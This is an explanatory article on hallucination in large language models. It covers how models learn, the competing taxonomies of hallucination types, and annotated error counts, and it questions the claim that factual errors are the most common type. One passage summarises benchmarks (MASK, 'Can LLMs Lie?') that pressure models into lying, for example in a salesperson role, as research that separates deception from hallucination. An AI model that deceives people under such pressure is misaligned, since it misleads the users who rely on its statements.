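# Hallucination in large language models: its types, and why factual errors are said to be the most common

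## What a language model learns and what counts as a hallucination

Hallucination usually means a fluent, believable statement by a large language model that is false or unsupported by the material the model was working from. Large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, take in text and produce more text. A hallucination can range from a wrong birthday to the title of a dissertation that nobody wrote. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, most experts agree that these systems cannot yet, with very high reliability, produce text free of false statements.

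### Learning to predict text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a string of tokens, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one according to those probabilities, adds it to the string and runs the model again, repeating this until the answer is complete. The model's probability for token i, given all the tokens before it, is written p(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁). Multiplying these probabilities for every token in a text gives the probability of the whole text.

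The probabilities depend on the model's weights, a very large set of numbers that are adjusted during training. In the first stage, pretraining, developers collect text from across the internet, remove duplicates and some harmful material, and train the model on what remains. When the model gives a low probability to the token that actually comes next, the training algorithm shifts the weights slightly to raise that probability. The result is called a base model, and producing it takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

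Predicting text well requires facts as well as grammar, since a model whose weights encode the capital of France will better predict sentences that mention it. But *Hallucination to Truth* (2025), a review of research on fact-checking, points out that the training objective rewards a likely continuation whether or not it is true. Dan Klein, a computer scientist at Berkeley, likewise calls the models "plausibility engines" in Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026).

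A base model only continues text, so it may well follow a question with more questions, as an exam paper would. Post-training turns it into an assistant. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) describes two steps. Developers first train the model further on pairs of instructions and good responses. They then train a second model to predict which of two responses people prefer, and use its scores to train the assistant to give responses people prefer. For mathematics and code, where a program can check the result, developers can reward correct answers directly. Post-training also affects whether the assistant guesses or declines to answer when its weights do not hold the answer.

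### Weights and prompt

An assistant's answer can draw on two stores of information. One is parametric knowledge, named after the model's parameters, or weights. *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025) describes it by a test of whether the model can produce a fact from its parameters alone, without an outside source. An early version of that test, the LAMA probe, measured how many facts from a collection pretrained models such as BERT and ELMo could recall without further training.

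The other store is the context, meaning everything in the prompt, including the question, any document the user has supplied and the conversation so far. The same content can be in either store. *RoDeL* (2026) describes a method for writing a document into a small add-on set of weights, so that the model can later answer questions about it without having it in the prompt. Because the weights persist, the document no longer takes up room in the prompt each time someone uses it.

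The text in a prompt can conflict with what a model's weights encode. *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* (2026) studies prompts that assert one colour for an object when the model's weights favour another. Models often follow the supplied text, but not always, and less reliably for well-known facts. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026), each unit increase in the logarithm of popularity cut the odds that a model would follow the supplied text by 31 to 40 per cent. The steepest drop was in a Llama model, which followed the text about 85 per cent of the time where its parametric knowledge was weak and about 54 per cent of the time where that knowledge was strong.

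A model's weights also become outdated, because they stop changing when training stops. The knowledge cutoff, the date after which the training data contains little or nothing, is imprecise. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), the documentation for a model released on 1 September 2026, gives a "reliable" cutoff of June 2026, meaning the date through which the model's knowledge is most extensive and reliable. The same page gives February 2025 for the older Claude Haiku 4.5, but Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* says that model was trained on data up to July 2025. Haiku 4.5 therefore knows less about the last five months of its training data than about earlier periods. A user who asks about those months is less likely to get a correct answer than one who asks about 2015, and the answer may not show this.

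Developers get around the cutoff with retrieval, in which software fetches documents, for instance through a web search, and adds them to the prompt before the model answers. This is one reason to distinguish a model from the product built on it. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with web access and other components. Testing the model alone can give quite different error rates from testing the whole system.

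### One question, answered twice

*Siren's Song in the AI Ocean* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025), a widely cited survey of hallucination, uses the example of a question about who the mother of Afonso II, the third king of Portugal, was. It gives the correct answer as Dulce Berenguer of Barcelona.

Suppose first that the user pastes in a short biography that lists Afonso's parents as Sancho I and Dulce of Barcelona, and then asks the question. The model receives the biography and the question as one string of tokens. Current models use a mechanism called attention, which lets them draw on any earlier token in the string when computing each new one. When the answer has reached "The mother of Afonso II was", the model can use the line about his parents, and it should give "Dulce" most of the probability. A model could do this even if its training data never mentioned Afonso. The user can also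 check the answer against the biography.

Without the biography in the prompt, the weights and the loop are the same, but the model can't read the name from the text. The probabilities then depend on what the weights retain about medieval Portuguese genealogy from pretraining. If the fact appeared often, "Dulce" may still be the most probable name. If it appeared once or twice, the weights may encode only roughly that a woman's name belongs here and that she was probably a queen from the Iberian peninsula. Several names then share the probability, and the software picks one of them. Zhang and colleagues print the answer "Queen Urraca of Castile", which is wrong but plausible because Urraca was Afonso's wife. It also reads as smoothly as the right answer would have.

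A document helps only if it contains the answer. Zhang and colleagues gave the model LLaMA 3.1 70B several paragraphs about Steve Jobs and asked which temple in Japan his mentor had returned to. It answered "Eihei-ji". The paragraphs did not mention the temple, so the model could produce a name only from recall, even though the question looked like a reading task.

### Abstention and calibration

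The useful reply in the Jobs case would have been that the text does not name the temple. Declining to answer in this way, or saying "I don't know", is called abstention. Assistants can fail to abstain even when the user invites them to. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to respond only if it knew. On three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn. They also asked three assistants, none of which searched the web, for the title of his dissertation, and got three different titles with three different years, all wrong. DeepSeek placed the degree at Harvard and Llama at MIT.

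The model gave three different dates in three attempts, which suggests that it had spread its probability over much of the calendar. How far such probabilities can be trusted depends on calibration, the agreement between how confident a model is and how often it is right. *Introduction to Large Language Models (LLMs) for dementia care and research* gives the example of a well-calibrated weather forecaster, for whom it rains on 30 per cent of the days with a 30 per cent forecast. Similarly, if a language model is well calibrated, 70 per cent of the answers it gives with a confidence of 0.7 should be correct.

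A calibrated model can still be inaccurate. A model that gave every day of the year the same probability of being Kalai's birthday would be perfectly calibrated, but any date it named would have a 364 in 365 chance of being wrong. Kalai and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that assigns equal probability to every possible string, which passes their calibration measure without any knowledge of the language. Calibration does provide a basis for abstaining, because a low probability on the best candidate is a reason to output "I don't know". Readers normally don't see this probability, so "His birthday is 3 July" looks the same to them whether the model gave that date a probability of 1 per cent or 99 per cent.

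### What the word covers

A working definition of hallucination that covers all these cases is plausible output that is false or unsupported relative to some reference. The paragraphs the user supplied don't support "Eihei-ji", even if the mentor really did go there. "Queen Urraca" involved no document, but it conflicts with the historical record. The main schemes for classifying hallucinations differ largely in which reference they use.

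Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, use a narrower definition that reserves the word "hallucination" for confident errors. They argue that nearly everything a current model writes is fluent, so requiring an error to be plausible in the weak sense rules out almost nothing, while a wrong answer that expresses no doubt gives the reader no cue to check it. They audited papers from five major conferences between 2021 and 2025 with "hallucination" in the title, and only 35 per cent defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of 24 first authors they surveyed, 23 agreed that hallucination and expressed uncertainty should be kept apart, and 4 reported having done so in their own work. Published hallucination rates are therefore hard to compare, since two papers can use the same word and count different things.

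Some critics also object to the word "hallucination" because in psychiatry it means a sensory experience without an outside stimulus. Smith, Greaves and Panch argue in *Hallucination or Confabulation?* (2023) that language models have no sensory experiences to be mistaken about. They and others prefer "confabulation", the clinical term for false details that a person produces without realising they are false and without meaning to deceive. The US standards body NIST lists the risk under that name, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Latest NIST Guidance Identifies Generative AI Risks and Corresponding Mitigation Strategies* (2024).

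"Confabulation" is also a psychiatric analogy, as *Confabulation* (2024) acknowledges, and researchers have given it conflicting technical definitions. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, it means an arbitrary error, one that comes and goes with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes gives the right protein variant and sometimes a wrong one. Kim and colleagues instead use "confabulation" for an error that persists however the question is rephrased. They call an error that sometimes gives way to the right answer a "semantic illusion", so the sotorasib error would be a semantic illusion under their definition. "Hallucination" is a poor metaphor, but researchers already use it, and replacing it with "confabulation" would not make their papers any easier to compare.

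Some false or unhelpful output falls outside the definition. Deception is the hardest kind to separate from hallucination, because a lie and a hallucination can consist of the same words. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) defines a lie as a statement that the speaker believes is false and intends the listener to accept. The benchmark tests a model on the same proposition under a neutral prompt and under one that pressures it to deceive, and treats the neutral answer as the model's belief. It scores the model as dishonest if the two answers conflict, and as inaccurate if the neutral answer conflicts with the facts. *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) draws a similar line, treating hallucination as the rate of untrue answers to ordinary questions and lying as the rate when the prompt supplies a motive, for instance by casting the model as a salesperson who must sell no matter what. By this distinction, DeepSeek-V3's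 false answers about Kalai's birthday were hallucinations, because the prompt gave it no motive to mislead.

When a user asks for a story about a dragon, the false sentences in it are not errors. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) accommodates this by treating truth as dependent on context, so a statement can be true within a hypothetical scenario even if it matches nothing in the real world. The story can still contain an error if it contradicts itself, for example by making the dragon green on one page and red on the next.

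A refusal to answer makes no claim about the question, so it cannot be a hallucination. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a model that, when asked to introduce the most popular task in language processing in 2022, apologises and suggests using a search engine. They classify this as "under-informativeness". A model that declined every question would have a hallucination rate of zero, so a low rate means little unless one also knows how often the model answered.

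### Three claims about hallucination

Three claims about these errors circulate widely, usually with a citation to the survey by Zhang and colleagues, whose own wording is weaker.

Factual errors are said to be the most common type of hallucination. Huang and colleagues write that factual contradiction, output that conflicts with checkable facts about the world, "occurs most frequently", but give no count. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a later survey, also calls factual inconsistency "the most common". Testing this claim requires checking a set of outputs for every type of error and counting all the errors found.

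A model can give a false answer because it learned from a false page or because it never learned the right answer. Web data is said to cause the errors because models learn from pages that contain fabricated and outdated statements, and such pages probably do some harm. But in the Afonso example, a model could name Urraca as his mother even if no page had ever said so. The mistakes on the web are therefore not enough to show that web data causes the errors.

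General-purpose models are said to hallucinate more than task-specific ones, which do a single job such as translation or summarisation. Huang and colleagues contrast the two and write that hallucination in general models is a distinct challenge to understand, but this doesn't establish that it happens more often. A fair comparison has to test both kinds of model on the same task, because people ask general models for facts, such as a person's birthday, that they wouldn't ask a translation system for.

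## The ways hallucinations are classified

Whether factual errors are the most common type of hallucination depends on how hallucinations are divided into types. Researchers have proposed several classifications since 2018, and some use the same terms in different senses. For example, "extrinsic hallucination" can mean a statement that adds information not found in the user's document or one that contradicts the model's training data. Maleki, Padmanabhan and Dutta (2024), in *AI Hallucinations*, searched fourteen databases for papers that define "AI hallucination" and found no consistent use of the term.

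### Translation and summarisation

In computer vision, "hallucination" originally had a favourable sense, referring to useful operations such as adding detail to a low-resolution image, according to *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022). *Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* (Agarwal, Wong-Fannjiang and colleagues, 2018) used the word for faulty translations that are "completely untethered from the source material". *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models* (2023) describes one test for this fault, which is to change the input slightly and check whether the translation becomes much worse. Researchers provoke the fault this way because it rarely appears when a system translates clean text.

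Ji and colleagues give an example in which a model translates a German sentence about the need for more rigorous controls as "Blood alone moves the wheel of history", followed by more in that vein. *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* (Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt, 2021) calls such output "detached" and output that repeats a phrase "oscillatory". In one oscillatory case, a sentence about the production of 30 million pizzas in 1995 became a rambling passage that mentioned the United States three times. Anyone who could read the source would notice either fault at once.

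Errors in summaries are harder to spot because the summary is usually fluent and on topic. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, therefore looked at individual stretches of words. By their definition, a summary contains a hallucination if any part of it lacks support in the document. Paraphrases and anything a reader could infer from the document don't count.

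They then divided hallucinations by where the content came from. Their main example is a BBC article about Zac Goldsmith, who had just won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London. One system's summary described Sadiq Khan, his Labour rival, as a "former London mayor". This is an intrinsic hallucination, because the system combined terms from the article in a way that misrepresents it. Another system called the candidate "Nigel Goldsmith". The name Nigel does not appear in the article, so this is an extrinsic hallucination, meaning one that adds content from outside the document.

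Another system dated the election to 2016. The article does not give the year, so "2016" is also an extrinsic hallucination, but it is correct. The BBC journalist who wrote the original summary also included the year. Maynez and colleagues call this a factual hallucination and argue that such additions are acceptable if they improve the summary and agree with both the document and background knowledge. They acknowledge that other researchers want summaries with no additions. Over 90 per cent of the extrinsic hallucinations in their own sample were wrong, but the definition also covers correct ones.

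### Contradicted or merely unsupported

The survey by Ji and colleagues extended the terms "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" hallucination to dialogue, question answering, translation and the description of data tables, and gave the definitions that most later papers cite. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source, while an extrinsic one adds something the source neither supports nor contradicts. If an article dates the approval of the first Ebola vaccine to 2019 and the summary gives 2021, the error is intrinsic. If an article on COVID-19 vaccines does not mention China and the summary adds that China has started clinical trials, the addition is extrinsic and may well be true. Ji and colleagues state that extrinsic hallucinations are "not always erroneous" and can make a text more informative, although most researchers treat them with caution because they can't be verified from the source.

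These definitions resemble the earlier ones but sort some errors differently. In one of the survey's translation examples, a Chinese sentence about Mike going to a bookshop is translated with "Jerry" in place of "Mike". Ji and colleagues classify this error as intrinsic because it contradicts the source. Maynez and colleagues classified "Nigel" for Zac Goldsmith as extrinsic, although it is also a wrong name that doesn't appear in the source. Two papers could therefore use standard definitions and still report different shares of intrinsic errors for the same outputs.

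The survey also separates faithfulness, which is agreement with the source, from factuality, which is agreement with the facts of the world. "2016" was true but did not agree with the source, while a careful summary of an inaccurate article agrees with its source and repeats the errors. Some earlier researchers had treated the source as "the fact", which makes the two words synonyms. Ji and colleagues apply the faithfulness standard strictly. They count a real person's email address as a hallucination if the model memorised it from the training data and the source does not contain it.

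The distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic hallucinations depends on having a source, which varies with the task. For a program that writes match reports, the source is a table of results. In the survey's example, the table gives the Houston Rockets 18 wins and 5 losses, but the system wrote "18-4" (intrinsic) and added that Houston had won two straight games (extrinsic). In a dialogue system, the source may be the conversation so far. For question answering, Ji and colleagues found no standard definition, but observed that researchers mostly treated world knowledge as the source. Under that convention, any factual mistake contradicts the source and counts as an intrinsic hallucination. Most questions to a chat assistant come without a document, so a scheme built for translation and summarisation either did not cover them or had to treat world knowledge as the source.

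### Conflicts with input, context and fact

In a survey first posted in September 2023 and published in a journal in 2025, Zhang and colleagues argue that the meaning of hallucination has expanded because language models now do so many different things. They sort hallucinations by what the output conflicts with.

An input-conflicting hallucination departs from the user's input, which may be an instruction, a text to work on, or both. In one example, the user asks for a summary of a paragraph that begins "My friend Hill and I love playing basketball together", and the model writes about Lucas instead of Hill. The summary is otherwise acceptable.

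In context-conflicting hallucination, a model contradicts what it wrote earlier. For example, a model asked about the NBA commissioner begins with Adam Silver, who holds the post, but a few sentences later refers to "Stern's words and actions". David Stern was Silver's predecessor. Zhang and colleagues suggest that models make such errors in long answers and conversations because they lose track of earlier text or fail to pick out the relevant part of it.

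Fact-conflicting hallucination disagrees with established world knowledge. The example is the answer "Queen Urraca" to the question about Afonso II's mother.

Despite its name, input-conflicting hallucination includes unsupported additions to the source as well as contradictions of it. The paragraphs about Steve Jobs neither supported nor contradicted the answer "Eihei-ji", but Zhang and colleagues call it "a clear case of input-conflicting hallucination". Ji and colleagues would call that answer extrinsic, whereas "Lucas" is intrinsic by their definition.

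The definition of fact-conflicting hallucination has also broadened. In a January 2024 summary of the survey, co-author Leyang Cui defined the type as content "not faithful to established world knowledge". The definition in the journal version also covers content that such knowledge cannot verify. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this is contentious, because many people would exempt an idea for a research paper, which cannot be looked up but may be sensible. They include all unverifiable content anyway to have a clear standard, and add that hallucinations are not always harmful.

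Taken literally, this rule means that an assistant asked for ten research ideas could produce ten fact-conflicting hallucinations without making a false statement. Counting by the rule will give a higher number of factual hallucinations than counting false statements. Most annotators probably would not apply it to brainstorming, but they could well apply it to an obscure biographical claim that they can neither confirm nor refute.

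Some poor answers fall outside all three types. If a model answers a question about the capital of France with "The capital of a European country", the response is true but useless, and Zhang and colleagues classify it as ambiguous. If it introduces four steps for changing a tyre but gives only two, the answer is incomplete.

### Research attention, web data and versatility

Zhang and colleagues write that recent research is "predominantly" about fact-conflicting hallucination "despite the importance of the other two types", which are conflicts with the input and with the context. They offer two possible reasons for this focus. First, researchers had already studied input and context conflicts at length in older systems, while factual errors are harder to evaluate because there is no single authoritative reference to check against. Second, factual errors do more damage in practical use. The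 statement is about what researchers study, and neither reason implies that factual errors are more frequent. Zhang and colleagues also remark that input and context conflicts are particularly likely when a model works with long texts.

Like the research it describes, the survey by Zhang and colleagues concentrates on fact-conflicting hallucination, and all 14 benchmarks in its main table measure that type. This emphasis reflects the survey's chosen focus, but a reader could easily take it to mean that most hallucinations are factual errors.

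They write that web collections used for training "often contain a significant amount of fabricated, outdated, or biased information", citing a 2023 paper by Penedo and colleagues, and that such data "may lead" models to hallucinate. They don't estimate how many hallucinations come from bad pages, or compare a model trained on web text with one trained on cleaner data.

They contrast the versatility of language models with earlier systems built for one task. Users expect a general model to work across many tasks, languages and subjects. This makes hallucinations harder to evaluate, because a free-form answer often has no fixed reference text to compare it with, and harder to mitigate, because a remedy has to work in all these settings. A general model does not necessarily hallucinate more often, however. A translation system could be easy to evaluate and still be wrong more often than a general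 model given the same sentence.

### Factuality and faithfulness

Huang and colleagues reorganised the types under two headings, factuality and faithfulness, and divided each of them further.

Factuality hallucinations are claims about the real world that either contradict known facts or can't be verified against established knowledge. Crediting Thomas Edison with the telephone is an entity error, a contradiction of the first kind, because Alexander Graham Bell invented it. Crediting Edison with inventing the light bulb is a relation error, because he only improved earlier designs. Claims that can't be verified are called fabrications. In an example from Huang and colleagues, a model is asked about the environmental effects of building the Eiffel Tower and answers that it drove the "Parisian tiger", an animal that never existed, to extinction. The same answer describes the tower as widely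 recognised for starting the green architecture movement. Huang and colleagues call this an overclaim, because there is no such consensus.

Faithfulness hallucinations are answers that conflict with the user's instructions, with the text the user supplied, or with themselves. For example, a model asked to translate "What is the capital of France?" into Spanish commits an instruction inconsistency if it answers in English that the capital is Paris. If the user's text places the source of the Nile in the Great Lakes region and the model places it in the mountains of central Africa, the error is a context inconsistency. A model commits a logical inconsistency if, when solving 2x + 3 = 11, it correctly reaches 2x = 8 and then gives x = 3.

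"The capital of France is Paris" is true, so a hallucination need not be false under this scheme either. The two surveys also use similar names for different types. What Huang and colleagues call context inconsistency is a conflict with text the user supplied, which Zhang and colleagues call input-conflicting. Zhang and colleagues' context-conflicting type is closer to what Huang and colleagues call logical inconsistency. Huang and colleagues also count additions as context inconsistency, such as when a model assumes a nurse is a woman although the user's text does not mention the nurse's sex.

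The survey that introduced the newer scheme justifies replacing the older one by claiming that hallucinations in language models "predominantly surface at factual levels", but it gives no count to support this. Its definition of factual contradiction includes the remark that this is the most frequent type, so anyone who adopts the scheme is likely to repeat the remark too. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* repeats both. In both surveys, the sentence goes on to attribute these errors to the way a model captures, stores and expresses factual knowledge, so the later version is almost certainly a paraphrase rather than independent evidence that factual errors are the most common.

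Huang and colleagues also narrow the older definition of extrinsic hallucination to output that cannot be verified against either the source or external knowledge bases. "2016" in the summary about Zac Goldsmith would no longer qualify, since anyone can look up the year of the election.

### Outdated answers

Both surveys count statements that conflict with real-world facts as hallucinations, and Huang and colleagues include answers that used to be correct. They write that when a question goes beyond a model's knowledge cutoff, the model often either invents an answer or gives an outdated one.

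Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, object to this. HalluLens is a set of hallucination tests from researchers at Meta and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, and one of its authors is Ziwei Ji, who led the 2022 survey. They argue that hallucination should mean inconsistency with what the model had access to, either in training or in the prompt. They keep the two old terms with new definitions:

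- Intrinsic hallucination is output inconsistent with the input, which includes content that the input does not support.
- Extrinsic hallucination is output inconsistent with the training data, on a point that the input neither supports nor refutes.

Bang and colleagues give the example of a model whose training data ends in September 2023 and which is asked about the latest Summer Olympics. The model answers that they took place in Tokyo in the summer of 2021. This is wrong as of December 2024, the date used in the example, because Paris had hosted the Games that year. They call the answer a factual error rather than a hallucination because it matches the model's training data. If the model had named Cape Town, which has never hosted the Olympics, the answer would have been an extrinsic hallucination. In another example, a user supplies a text in which the 2024 Olympics took place on Mars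 and asks where they took place according to that text. The model answers Paris, which is true but is an intrinsic hallucination because it contradicts the supplied text.

Bang and colleagues give two main arguments for separating hallucination from factuality. First, judging factuality requires an authority outside the model, which can be hard to find and is sometimes controversial, whereas hallucination is judged against the training data and the prompt, which are definite collections of text. Second, the remedies differ. A model can avoid hallucinating without new knowledge, by abstaining, while an outdated model needs new information, for instance through retrieval.

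Bang and colleagues state in HalluLens that output is not a hallucination if any part of the training data supports it. Many web pages probably credit Edison with inventing the light bulb, and Huang and colleagues use this belief as an example of a falsehood that models learn from frequent repetition. By the HalluLens definition, a model that repeats it is wrong but isn't hallucinating. Bad web data can still cause hallucinations in this sense, for example when pages contradict each other and the model produces something that matches none of them. But a statement copied from a fabricated or outdated page can't be an extrinsic hallucination. The claim that web data causes hallucinations by supplying such statements therefore makes sense only if hallucination includes factual error in general.

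There is a good case for that broader use. Someone who travels relying on an outdated visa rule is no better off because the rule was once in the training data. Users and others outside the company usually can't check whether it was, because developers seldom publish their training data. Even the Tokyo answer is not entirely excusable, because the model could have given its cutoff date or said that another Games might have taken place since.

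Training data is hard to inspect, which also affects how researchers apply the narrower definition. Bang and colleagues assume that most advanced models are trained on Wikipedia. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026) adopts their definitions and uses Wikipedia as a stand-in for what a model should have learned. In one of the tests, a language model writes questions and reference answers from Wikipedia pages, and another marks each response as correct or incorrect. This is hard to distinguish from a factuality test that treats Wikipedia as the authority. The two differ when Wikipedia has changed since the model's cutoff, or when the model learned something different from another site.

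Asking about invented entities avoids much of this problem. Bang and colleagues, for example, ask about Storyhouse, a Hong Kong bookshop that does not exist, so no training data can support a description of it. But Agnimo and colleagues point out that the score on this test measures whether the model rejects the false premise, and does not directly identify the made-up statements.

The narrower definition is useful to a developer deciding whether a model needs newer information or needs to get better at declining to answer. The broader one is better for estimating how often an assistant will mislead people. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) argues that all these taxonomies classify a text by its relation to a reference and ignore its relation to the reader. They therefore give the same label to a hedged error that the reader discounts and a confident error that the reader acts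 on.

Papers published since HalluLens have given "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" still more meanings. Cossio (2025), in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*, defines extrinsic hallucination as output inconsistent with "training data or reality". The Tokyo answer fits this definition because it is inconsistent with reality, even though it agrees with the training data. Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Target-Aware Curation of Hallucination Stress Tests for Large Language Models*, use "intrinsic" for errors of interpretation or reasoning and "extrinsic" for additions that go beyond what the source implies. They offer these definitions only for their own experiments and note that other papers use the words differently.

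### A definition with the reference left open

*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) proposes a single formula meant to cover all of these uses. It begins with a prompt that contains the sentence "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street in London" and asks where he lives. The model replies that Holmes is a fictional character with no real address. A summarisation researcher might call the reply a hallucination because it contradicts the text, while a question-answering researcher might not, because it is true.

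The definition has four main parts:

- The reference world W is whatever the evaluator treats as the standard of truth. It consists of possible states, possible histories (such as instructions and earlier messages) and rules about which combinations are allowed. It can be a document, a database, a web page or a game.
- The view function V picks out the part of W that is relevant to the input x. In the worked examples this is the part the model can see.
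- The conflict policy P determines which source prevails when sources disagree.
- The truth function T takes the input x and a single claim c and returns true, false or unknown.

An evaluator breaks the model's output into individual claims. The output is a hallucination if and only if at least one of those claims is false for the given input.

In one example, a user asks for a summary of an article about a company, TechCorp, whose revenue of $2.1 billion missed analysts' expectations of $2.3 billion. The model writes that TechCorp exceeded expectations with revenue of $2.1 billion. W is the article, and P gives it priority over outside knowledge. T returns true for the revenue and false for the comparison with expectations, and one false claim is enough to make the summary a hallucination. In another example, a user asks who won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature, and the model answers Haruki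 Murakami when the winner was Jon Fosse. The model has no document to consult, so its view is empty, but W still contains the record of prize winners and the claim is false. The formula also applies to actions. If a model controlling a web browser tries to click a "Submit" button on a page whose only buttons confirm or cancel a payment, it has in effect claimed that the button exists.

The formula does not settle the disagreement over the Tokyo answer, because the result depends on W and the formula does not specify which W to use. If W is the world in December 2024, T returns false and the answer is a hallucination, as Huang and colleagues would say. If W is the training data up to September 2023, T returns true and the answer is not a hallucination, as Bang and colleagues would say. In the Sherlock Holmes example, the result depends on P, which determines whether the supplied text or general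 knowledge prevails.

Liu and colleagues largely accept this. They write that their framework "does not eliminate all choices", that open-ended questions have no complete reference world, and that conflict policies can be subjective. They ask evaluators to state the choices they already make, which would make published hallucination rates easier to compare. Their companion benchmark, HalluWorld, uses artificial worlds such as chess positions partly because those worlds provide a complete reference.

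Their stronger claim, that the definition subsumes earlier ones, is harder to accept because the definition counts only false claims as hallucinations, not "unknown" ones. An addition that the source neither supports nor contradicts is naturally "unknown", yet the survey by Ji and colleagues defines extrinsic hallucination as exactly this kind of addition. An evaluator can count such additions as hallucinations by adding a rule that the source is complete, so that anything missing from it is false, much as Liu and colleagues do in the TechCorp example. But "2016" would then count as false in a summary of the article about Zac Goldsmith, although it is correct. The unverifiable research ideas that Zhang and colleagues include are even harder to cover, since no document is meant to list every sensible idea. T could return false for everything unverifiable, but then "unknown" would have no function.

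Liu and colleagues also want to reserve the word "hallucination" for errors in a model's picture of the world. This excludes cases in which a model may be uncertain but answers confidently because training has rewarded it for doing so. The formula cannot separate the two because it uses only the claims in the output. Under it, DeepSeek-V3's three wrong dates for Adam Kalai's birthday are hallucinations whether they came from false knowledge or a habit of guessing. To tell which, an evaluator would need evidence about the model's internal state or its behaviour under other prompts.

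### One conversation under every scheme

A made-up conversation illustrates the differences. In December 2024, a user asks a model with a September 2023 cutoff which city hosted the most recent Summer Olympics. The model answers "Tokyo". The user then pastes in a one-line note, "Tokyo hosted the Summer Olympics from 23 July to 8 August 2021", and asks for a short summary. The model repeats that Tokyo was the host and adds that the Games had been due to take place in 2020, which is true but not in the note. It then praises the "Kitamura Velodrome", which doesn't exist, and ends by thanking Osaka as the host city.

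The table applies each published definition to the four statements. Some cells are a matter of interpretation, especially where a scheme was not designed for this kind of case.

| Scheme | Outdated answer: "Tokyo" | True addition: planned for 2020 | Invented entity: Kitamura Velodrome | Contradiction: Osaka as host |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agarwal and colleagues | Does not apply | None, output still tied to source | None, output still tied to source | None, output still tied to source |
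| Maynez and colleagues | Does not apply | Extrinsic, factual | Extrinsic, not factual | Extrinsic, not factual |
| Ji and colleagues | Intrinsic, if world knowledge is the source | Extrinsic | Extrinsic | Intrinsic |
| Zhang and colleagues | Fact-conflicting | Input-conflicting | Input- and fact-conflicting | Input-, context- and fact-conflicting |
| Huang and colleagues | Factual contradiction | Context inconsistency | Factual fabrication, context inconsistency | Factual contradiction, context and logical inconsistency |
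| Bang and colleagues | None, factual error only | Intrinsic | Intrinsic and extrinsic | Intrinsic |
| Cossio | Extrinsic | None | Extrinsic | Intrinsic and extrinsic |
| Lee and colleagues | Does not apply | Extrinsic | Extrinsic | Intrinsic |
| Liu and colleagues, W = the world in December 2024 | Hallucination | None | Hallucination | Hallucination |
| Liu and colleagues, W = the training data | None | None | None, unknown | Hallucination |
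| Liu and colleagues, W = the note | Does not apply | None, unknown | None, unknown | Hallucination |

The four statements contain between zero and four hallucinations, depending on the row. The true addition is the hardest to classify. It is intrinsic under Bang and colleagues' definition, extrinsic under Ji and colleagues' definition, and not a hallucination if the reference is the real world. Even the indefensible claim about the velodrome does not count as a hallucination in the last two rows, because neither reference contradicts it. An evaluator who treated the training data or the note as complete would mark the claim "false" instead.

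The row for Zhang and colleagues also shows how allowing only one label per statement can distort a count of types. Three of the four statements are fact-conflicting and three are input-conflicting, so neither type is more common. The statements about the velodrome and Osaka are both types. Annotators would count three factual errors and one input conflict if they labeled those two "fact-conflicting", and the reverse if they labeled them "input-conflicting".

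## Counts of error types in annotated outputs

Several studies since 2020 have labelled and counted hallucinations in models' outputs, mostly with models from 2023 or earlier. Annotators found more unsupported additions than contradictions when the models worked from a source text. In studies without a source text, they recorded only factual errors, because their labelling schemes had no other type. Neither kind of count can show that factual errors outnumber the other types.

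### Summaries of BBC articles

Maynez and colleagues picked 500 BBC articles at random and collected five one-sentence summaries of each, four from summarisation systems and one from the BBC journalist. Three trained annotators compared each of the 2,500 summaries with its article and marked any intrinsic hallucinations, which misuse the article's content, and extrinsic ones, which add content that isn't in the article. Agreement was substantial, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.67 to 0.73, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

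The percentages below show the share of summaries in which all three annotators gave at least one word the same label. The other columns give the total number of passages that the three annotators marked.

| Writer | Summaries with an intrinsic hallucination | Summaries with an extrinsic hallucination | Intrinsic passages | Extrinsic passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PtGen | 19.9% | 63.3% | 625 | 1,424 |
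| TConvS2S | 17.7% | 71.5% | 518 | 1,556 |
| TranS2S | 19.1% | 68.1% | 589 | 1,556 |
| BertS2S | 16.9% | 64.1% | 530 | 1,520 |
| BBC journalist | 7.4% | 73.1% | 276 | 1,807 |

Among the four systems, extrinsic hallucinations were three to four times as common as intrinsic ones when counted by summary, but only two to three times as common when counted by passage. The unit of counting can also change which system looks worse. PtGen had fewer extrinsic passages than BertS2S, but they were longer on average and contained more words in total (12,075 versus 9,302).

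The journalists added outside content more often than any system did. Their summaries are the articles' opening sentences, which often contain facts that the rest of the article does not repeat. The systems had learned from about 204,000 pairs of such summaries and articles, so they had in effect learned to add outside content. Systems trained on other summaries might well have a different ratio of error types.

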